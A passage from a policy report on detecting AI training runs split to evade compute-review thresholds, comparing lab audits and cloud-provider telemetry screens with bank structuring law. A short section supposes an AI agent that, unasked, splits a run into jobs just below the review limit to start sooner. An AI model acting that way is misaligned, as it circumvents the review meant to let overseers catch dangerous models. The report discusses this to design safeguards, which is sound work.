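These figures leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so the true totals are higher. They also cover only published work on pretraining, and leading companies may keep their most expensive experiments secret. The compute used to develop an innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and about half of such projects would exceed the invented laboratory's limit. Fewer than half would include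 a single run that large, because each project's total covers all its runs.

Exempting all exploratory work could also leave most of a laboratory's research compute outside review. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an earlier estimate that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of its models. However, much of the exempted compute would have been in runs too small to need review anyway.

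Anthropic's figures don't show how large this share is today. IT之家 and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* both give the 6% figure for safety, but neither separates experiments from final training runs. They also disagree about what a 12% figure measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-led research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, while IT之家 reports that safety made up about 12% of the compute within AI-led research. A standard for publishing these numbers would need to define each category precisely enough to prevent conflicting readings.

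How much this matters depends on what a rule is for. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling compute while labor stays the same would speed up progress by a factor of 2^0.45, which is about 37% faster. If the exponent is even roughly right, a government that wants to slow AI development has to count experiments. A laboratory that wants to catch dangerous models has less reason to count them, because whatever the team learned from small experiments shows up in the large model, which the laboratory reviews if it is over the limit.

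An experiment honestly labeled as exploratory can also become a product later, which makes the label misleading. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", and it became the company's main product. A laboratory may never log the decision to use an experiment's weights in a product.

### Reviewing a run when someone uses its weights

A laboratory could base its rule on how a run is later used, which is easier to check than what the team intended. A team could call a run of any size exploratory until the run's weights, or data it generated, go into a deployed model. The laboratory would then review the model's whole lineage.

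The use-based rule removes most of the reward for a false label. In the invented example of a 49-day run on 1,000 chips, a team that declares a production run and files on the day the run starts gets its two-week review during training, so it can have a finished and reviewed model on day 49. A team that calls the same run an ablation has to wait for review after training and can ship on day 63 at the earliest. The false label can therefore delay release by two weeks, whereas under the laboratory's current exemption it saves two weeks.

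The rule also encourages teams to separate production runs from exploratory ones themselves. Suppose applying for review takes a team one working day, and deciding to release a model without having applied delays the release by two weeks. A team should then apply in advance whenever it sees more than a 10% chance of shipping the model. A team running a real ablation is unlikely to ship it, so it would rather risk the delay. If the laboratory trains 20 large ablations a year and ships two, reviewers spend four weeks on those two instead of 40 weeks on all 20.

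Teams have few easy ways around the rule if the records are good. A team could repeat the successful experiment from scratch to avoid carrying over any weights, but the new run would be just as large and would need its own review. It could instead train a smaller model on the experimental model's outputs, but those outputs count as generated data. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would help here, because it records whether model-generated text is later used in training.

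Some kinds of influence are harder to classify. An exploratory model might choose documents for another model's training data without writing any of them, write the code for the production run, or score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The EU leaves such scoring models out of its compute count. The simplest internal rule is to treat regular use by the company's own staff or agents as deployment. Otherwise, a laboratory where AI leads a quarter of the research would let its newest models do a great deal of work before anyone had reviewed them.

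The serious weakness is that review comes after the laboratory has already run the risks of training, so it can stop the release but can't undo earlier harm. If the model from the 49-day run sits on a server for two months before someone decides to ship it, no reviewer sees it during that time. Thieves could have copied the weights by then. During reinforcement learning, the model may also have used software tools, some of which could reach systems outside the experiment.

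Reviewers are also under even more pressure to approve in a late review than in one during training. By the end, the invented run has cost about $2.1 million at $1.80 per chip-hour, and a product team and perhaps a customer are waiting for the decision.

The laboratory can reduce these risks by attaching conditions to the exploratory label. Before launching any run above the limit, the team would have to register it, name an owner and arrange secure storage for the weights. The model could not use tools that reach outside the experiment, and staff could not use it for other work. Within 90 days of the end of training, the team would have to delete the weights or submit them for review. These conditions are a small burden on an honest researcher, but they make work harder for a team that secretly wants a product, because it needs to show the model to people.

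Some runs should need advance review whether they are exploratory or production work, because the danger arises during training. A run much larger than any the laboratory has reviewed may produce abilities that nobody there has seen, even if nobody plans to sell the result. The same is true of a run that trains a model to find security flaws.

A use-based rule does not cover large exploratory runs that never lead to a product. For a similar problem, Dean and Larsen suggest that a company publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects it had not counted as capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. A laboratory could sample its exploratory runs in the same way, so that a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be 20 times as likely to be picked as one of 10^23. An experienced researcher from another team could then ask what the run was meant to find out, what it found and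 where the weights are now. A team that ran a real experiment can usually answer all three questions in a few minutes, even if the experiment failed.

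## Can split runs be caught without accusing the innocent?

A laboratory with good records can catch most split runs without accusing anyone, because it can add up linked runs and review the total regardless of why the team worked in stages. A regulator who has to piece a run together from several companies' records sees less and will flag many customers who have done nothing wrong. The harm to those customers depends largely on what the regulator does next.

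### What a laboratory can see

A laboratory that audits itself has the job log, the checkpoints and the staff accounts that show who started each job. If each log entry records which checkpoint the job loaded and which it saved, a short program can calculate the lineage-based sum every night. When a total passes the limit, the program can open a review form with the linked jobs already filled in, and the team can complete it without being accused of splitting the run.

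The weak point is gaps in the records. An engineer may copy a checkpoint into a new folder and lose the link to the run that produced it, usually through carelessness. The laboratory can avoid most of these gaps by having the cluster's software record lineage automatically. If a job loads weights of unknown origin, the software can hold it until someone explains where the weights came from. Staff would find this annoying for the first few months, because many old checkpoints have no record.

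An outside auditor should also test whether the log is complete by picking some hours when the cluster's meter shows the chips were busy and asking for the log entry that accounts for each. Tracing log entries back to chip use won't reveal a job that is missing from the log. A missing entry is a fault in the laboratory's records, and the auditor can report it without suspecting any particular team.

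### A method for cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud provider could do some of this checking. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that the provider record each job's hardware, running time and energy use, and how much data moved between machines and in and out of the cluster. Some providers also record how busy the chips are. The provider would not look at the customer's code, training data or settings.

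The provider first classifies each job. A job is "training" if the customer declares it as training or if it exceeds all three set limits, which cover total operations, operations per second, and the speed at which machines exchange data. An undeclared job that exceeds one or two of the limits is "potentially training", and one that exceeds none is "non-training". Where the law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job's total, so that the provider still notices pieces a hundredth the size of the threshold.

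The provider then adds up the computation in each customer's possible training jobs in three ways. The first total covers jobs that run one after another. The second covers jobs that run at the same time, but only if they exchange more than a set amount of data, since the parts of one training run normally have to keep sending each other updates. The third combines both kinds. The provider flags the customer for inspection if any total reaches the legal threshold, or if the jobs together run fast enough to train a frontier model within about three or four years. This method covers the whole period from the customer's first job to its last, including jobs booked for later, while the cash rule covers one business day.

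Suppose a customer books five jobs in a row, each of 3 × 10^25 operations. Each is well below 10^26, but the fourth brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26, so the provider can flag the customer before that job starts.

The provider would also flag a customer that trained five unrelated models in a row, because it can't see which checkpoint each job loaded. The speed test is even broader. Training a model with 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,100 of the chips in the earlier examples running at half their peak speed. A customer that used 4,000 of these chips for two weeks would exceed that speed, even though its job used only 2.4 × 10^24 operations, less than 3% of the legal threshold.

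Seferis and Fist would rather inspect a harmless job than miss a dangerous one. They assume that a needless inspection is a small burden, since only a few companies can afford frontier training. That is reasonable for a company with its own compliance staff, but a startup or university group might lose weeks if its provider suspended the job during the inspection.

The method also depends on assumptions about the market. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of hosting frontier training. These providers would have to verify their customers' identities and share reports on large jobs with each other or with a central body. The reports could identify customers by number instead of name. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. They aim to make evasion take three years or more, by which time other developers would be well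 ahead, but do not claim to make it impossible.

The case for this method rests on its design. Seferis and Fist did not test it on real job records, and they acknowledge that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) correctly identified 98.9% of training runs and mistook 3.06% of other runs for training, using its own test runs. Those results are encouraging for the sorting step, but nobody has shown how many customers the whole method would flag in an ordinary month. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* questions the reliance on large, detectable computing sites and recommends countermeasures such as whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

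### What a regulator depends on

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues explain why it is hard to combine records from different providers. A single provider can fairly easily spot a run spread over its own data centers, because it sees all of them. If the customer in the example buys three of its five jobs from one provider and two from another, the first sees 9 × 10^25 operations and the second 6 × 10^25, both below 10^26. To detect the run, the providers would have to pool their records, but details of a customer's training runs are commercially sensitive, and competitors that exchange them may break antitrust law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also calls detection without shared information "challenging".

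Having few providers makes the largest split runs easier to catch. If there were nine, and each added up all of a customer's operations, a customer who split a run of 10^27 operations among them would exceed 10^26 at one or more. Catching smaller split runs would still require providers to share records.

US banks may legally share information with one another about possible money laundering, and cloud providers could ask for similar permission. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an annual report from the Treasury bureau that collects banks' suspicious-activity reports, counts more than 7,200 financial institutions registered to share. Banks file suspicious-activity reports when they suspect a customer of certain crimes, including structuring. About 65,000 of that year's 4.8 million reports, or 1.4%, mentioned shared information, so permission to share evidently does not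 mean that companies will do it often.

Under a second US program, police and other agencies with credible evidence against someone can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold an account for that person. Agencies made 1,065 requests in fiscal 2025, covering 6,883 people and organizations. An AI regulator could similarly ask cloud providers about one customer at a time. Providers would disclose much less of their customers' confidential data, and customers whom nobody suspects would be left alone. But the regulator would first need some other reason to suspect a customer, such as a tip from an employee of the developer.

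Neither arrangement covers a developer that owns its data centers, as Google does, because the provider and the customer are the same company. The regulator has to rely on the developer's own records and look for contradictions in them. A 2025 study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, discusses checking a declared compute figure by comparing an estimate based on hardware use with one based on the model's size and data. It also considers protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters to find runs that nobody declared. Foreign providers are another problem. Seferis and Fist see politics as the main obstacle to shared reporting, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common system.

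### Why most flags would be mistaken

Even an accurate screen raises mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a large provider has 10,000 groups of related jobs, and customers have deliberately split 20 of them to avoid review. A screen that catches 90% of the deliberate splits and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 18 deliberate splits and about 100 innocent groups.

| | Deliberate splits | Other groups | Total |
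|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,880 | 9,882 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 118 flags (15%) are for deliberate splits. A provider that suspended every flagged customer would be wrong about five times out of six, even though the screen correctly clears 99% of innocent groups.

An inspector should therefore respond to a flag by talking to the people involved. If each conversation takes half an hour, covering all 118 groups would take 59 hours. Full investigations of two weeks each would take 236 weeks, or about five years of one person's work, and most of that time would be spent investigating people who had done nothing wrong.

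These results depend heavily on how common deliberate splitting is. If customers had split 200 groups instead of 20, the same screen would produce 180 correct flags and 98 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flags would be correct. Nobody knows the real rate, and a small random audit would not reveal it. If an auditor checked 300 groups chosen at random and found no deliberate splits, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or 100 groups in 10,000.

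The laboratory's own lineage-based sum largely avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on why a team worked in stages. False alarms return when the laboratory tries to link runs by timing or purpose, or to decide who meant to avoid review.

### What banks report, and who reads it

US financial institutions filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2025, nearly 59,000 a day. Most of these reports go unread. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 through 2023. Some agencies also download the data into their own systems, but in 2023 agencies opened fewer than 3% of the decade's reports even when those systems are counted.

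One reason for the volume of reports is that the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. The equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% every year since 2014. A laboratory's fixed compute limit can also become too low. As chips get faster, ordinary experiments grow past the limit, and reviewers spend more of their time on them.

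Aggregation also adds some noise. Banks told GAO that they sometimes found the rules for combining transactions unclear, and some police agencies said that large combined reports on unrelated people were useless to them. A provider that added up a university's jobs would have the same problem, because the total might cover thirty research groups working independently.

A report that nobody opens when it is filed can still become useful later. In two-thirds of the new cases that criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect already had a currency report on file. But by FinCEN's figures, only about 1% of the new cases began with a currency report, while about 10% began with a suspicious-activity report. The routine currency reports mostly helped investigators who already had a suspect. A laboratory's job log may be useful in the same way, as a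 record to consult after a colleague raises a concern.

Suspicious-activity reports are supposed to be more selective, but banks have often filed them just to be safe. John Hurley, the Treasury under secretary responsible for this system, called it "a foolish waste of time" for banks to report structuring by businesses they know are legitimate (*Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*, September 2025). He was more concerned that banks sometimes close such customers' accounts. A cloud provider under similar pressure might drop a small research customer rather than answer questions about it every month.

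The following month, FinCEN and four other agencies that supervise banks and credit unions published *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). It says that one or more transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a report. The bank must file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed the transactions to evade reporting. The guidance leaves the law unchanged, and banks must still look for structuring.

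A laboratory could apply the same standard to training runs. If a run used 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP and the limit was 10^24, the auditor would need evidence beyond the run's size to flag it, such as a later run that continued from its checkpoint. This would hold even if the log showed bunching just below the limit.

Under the guidance, banks also don't have to document a decision not to file. FinCEN says a short statement is usually enough for banks that want a record anyway. A laboratory with a hundred flags a year should keep such statements. Writing "node failure on March 3, logs checked" takes a minute, and the next auditor won't have to ask the team the same question.

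### Seizures before questions

Some small-business owners lost money under the structuring law before anyone asked them for an explanation. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, examined a random sample of cases from fiscal 2012 to 2014. The reviewers could identify the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of these (91%), they found no sign that the money came from crime or was connected with any crime other than the alleged structuring and, in 21 cases, a tax violation.

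Agents had relied mainly on patterns of deposits and withdrawals. TIGTA studied warrant applications and similar documents from 235 cases. Agents listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 89% of these cases, and transactions on consecutive days in 86%. They used an interview with the owner to justify the seizure in only six cases. Agents usually seized the money and interviewed the owner later, often the same day and before the owner knew about the seizure.

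Many owners had structured their deposits, even though their money was lawful. Of the 229 whose interviews TIGTA could read, 141 knew that large cash transactions required a form and admitted keeping theirs under $10,000. But 54 had a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted how much cash they could carry. In 43 of those cases, TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered the explanation.

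The government kept $17.1 million from 231 owners for whom TIGTA found no other offense, an average of about $74,000 each. In the 252 cases involving lawful money, only one owner got as far as a judge's decision. She won because the government had missed a filing deadline, so no court ruled on whether the pattern of transactions in any of these cases amounted to structuring.

Federal, state and local agencies also stood to gain, because those that helped with a case could ask for up to 80% of the forfeited money. By September 2015 they had been promised 44% of the money forfeited in recent structuring cases. A laboratory does not pay its auditors this way, but it might judge them by how many split runs they find, and that would reward them for ignoring good explanations.

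The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in unusual circumstances. Criminal investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year. The *Taxpayer First Act* of 2019 lets the IRS seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. The IRS must try to find and notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner requests a hearing in time, the IRS must return the property unless a court finds probable cause, normally within 30 days of the request.

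IRS officials seized the money first because an owner who was warned might move it. A laboratory has less need to hurry because it can copy the job log and checkpoints before talking to the team, and the work can continue in the meantime. If the model looks dangerous enough to stop the run, the laboratory should tell the team why on the same day and set a date when the hold will end unless a reviewer renews it.

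### Ordinary reasons for stages, and signs of intent

Teams run training in stages for many reasons that have nothing to do with review, and most of these reasons leave traces.

| Reason for the stages | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failed | Error reports, and a restart from the last checkpoint soon afterwards | No errors, and every stage ends just below the limit |
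| The cluster group books chips in fixed blocks | Other teams' runs stop after the same number of days | Longer blocks were free, and the team declined them |
| Early results changed the plan | Test results from before the decision to continue | An order for the full run's data, placed before the first stage |
| Managers released the budget in parts | A separate funding request for each stage | One approval for the whole sum at the start |

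An entry in the last column is not proof of splitting. A team may order all its data at once to get a discount and still decide honestly after the first stage whether to go on. The auditor should show the team the conflicting records and let it answer before drawing a conclusion.

To punish someone, the laboratory has to show that the person split a run, knew the rule and meant to evade it, as in a US structuring case. The notice on the launch form provides most of the evidence that the person knew the rule, so the laboratory mainly needs to prove that they meant to evade it.

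Bank employees often supplied that evidence in the seizure cases. Agents had interviewed bank staff in 93 of the 235 files that TIGTA studied, and a teller might remember a customer who tried to take back some of the cash after learning that the bank would have to report it. A laboratory can collect similar evidence if its launch form saves every draft. Suppose an engineer enters a run of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, sees a notice that the run needs review, and changes the entry to 7 × 10^23. The change could be a sensible decision to try a smaller run first. But if the engineer also states that the team won't continue from the checkpoint, and the team continues from it two weeks later, the laboratory has good evidence of purpose.

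Auditors should look just as hard for evidence in the team's favor. In 29% of the same files, the owners had also made cash transactions above $10,000, which suggests they weren't always trying to avoid reports. A team that sent three other large runs to review in the same months deserves similar credit.

The standard of proof should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the provider's inspectors check the records behind the 118 flags and clear nine out of ten innocent groups, without clearing any guilty ones. That leaves 18 deliberate splits and ten innocent groups, so each remaining group is more likely guilty than not, which is the standard the US government must meet to keep seized money. But punishing all 28 would punish ten innocent customers. A laboratory can review a run on much weaker evidence, because a mistaken review wastes only two weeks, but it should be nearly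 certain before it dismisses anyone. The no-fault rule for late disclosure would cover teams that come forward on their own.

### When an AI agent starts the jobs

Intent is harder to establish when an AI agent plans the work. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to finish the 49-day training plan as soon as possible. The agent finds that jobs below 10^24 FLOP start without a wait, so it schedules three jobs of 7 × 10^23 FLOP each. The engineer never asked for a split. It is hard to say whether the agent "meant" to avoid review, and a structuring rule written for people doesn't settle the question.

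The laboratory can still apply most of its rules. The lineage-based sum works the same way whoever started the jobs, and so does Seferis and Fist's method, which adds up jobs by customer. To assign responsibility, the laboratory can link each agent's account to a named employee, who answers the launch form's question about continuing from the checkpoint. An investigator can then read the employee's instructions, check whether the review rule was in the agent's context, and find out whether the employee saw the schedule. An employee who noticed the three jobs and understood why they were that size bears much the same responsibility as one who split the run by hand.

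If agents keep splitting runs that nobody asked them to split, disciplining employees won't help much. The laboratory should change the agents' instructions so that they treat linked jobs as one run, and have the scheduling software enforce this. This already matters at Anthropic, where Claude leads part of the research. One employee there may be responsible for more jobs than they could read about in a day, so it is less fair to infer from the log alone that they knew a run had been split.

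### Whether anyone has been caught

Seferis and Fist describe several ways to split a run, but their scenarios are hypothetical and they name no developer that has done it to avoid review. This is no evidence either way about whether laboratories do so.

Outsiders would find it hard to discover a real case of a split run. TIGTA could draw a sample of 300 investigations because thousands of banks had been sending reports to the government for decades. But according to Seferis and Fist, cloud providers' reporting on large training jobs is only partly in place, and developers do not publish their job logs. Splitting a run would also break few rules, since California does not ban it and the European Commission has been able to fine providers only since August.

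To confirm a case, someone independent would have to establish which runs belonged together, what the rule required at the time and why the team divided the work. The most likely source of this evidence is an employee with access to the logs, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers. Laboratories could also publish each year how many groups of runs their auditors questioned, how many had an ordinary explanation and how many were deliberate splits. The figures would depend on the laboratories' honesty, but they would give regulators a first estimate of how common the problem is before they design a screen for it.
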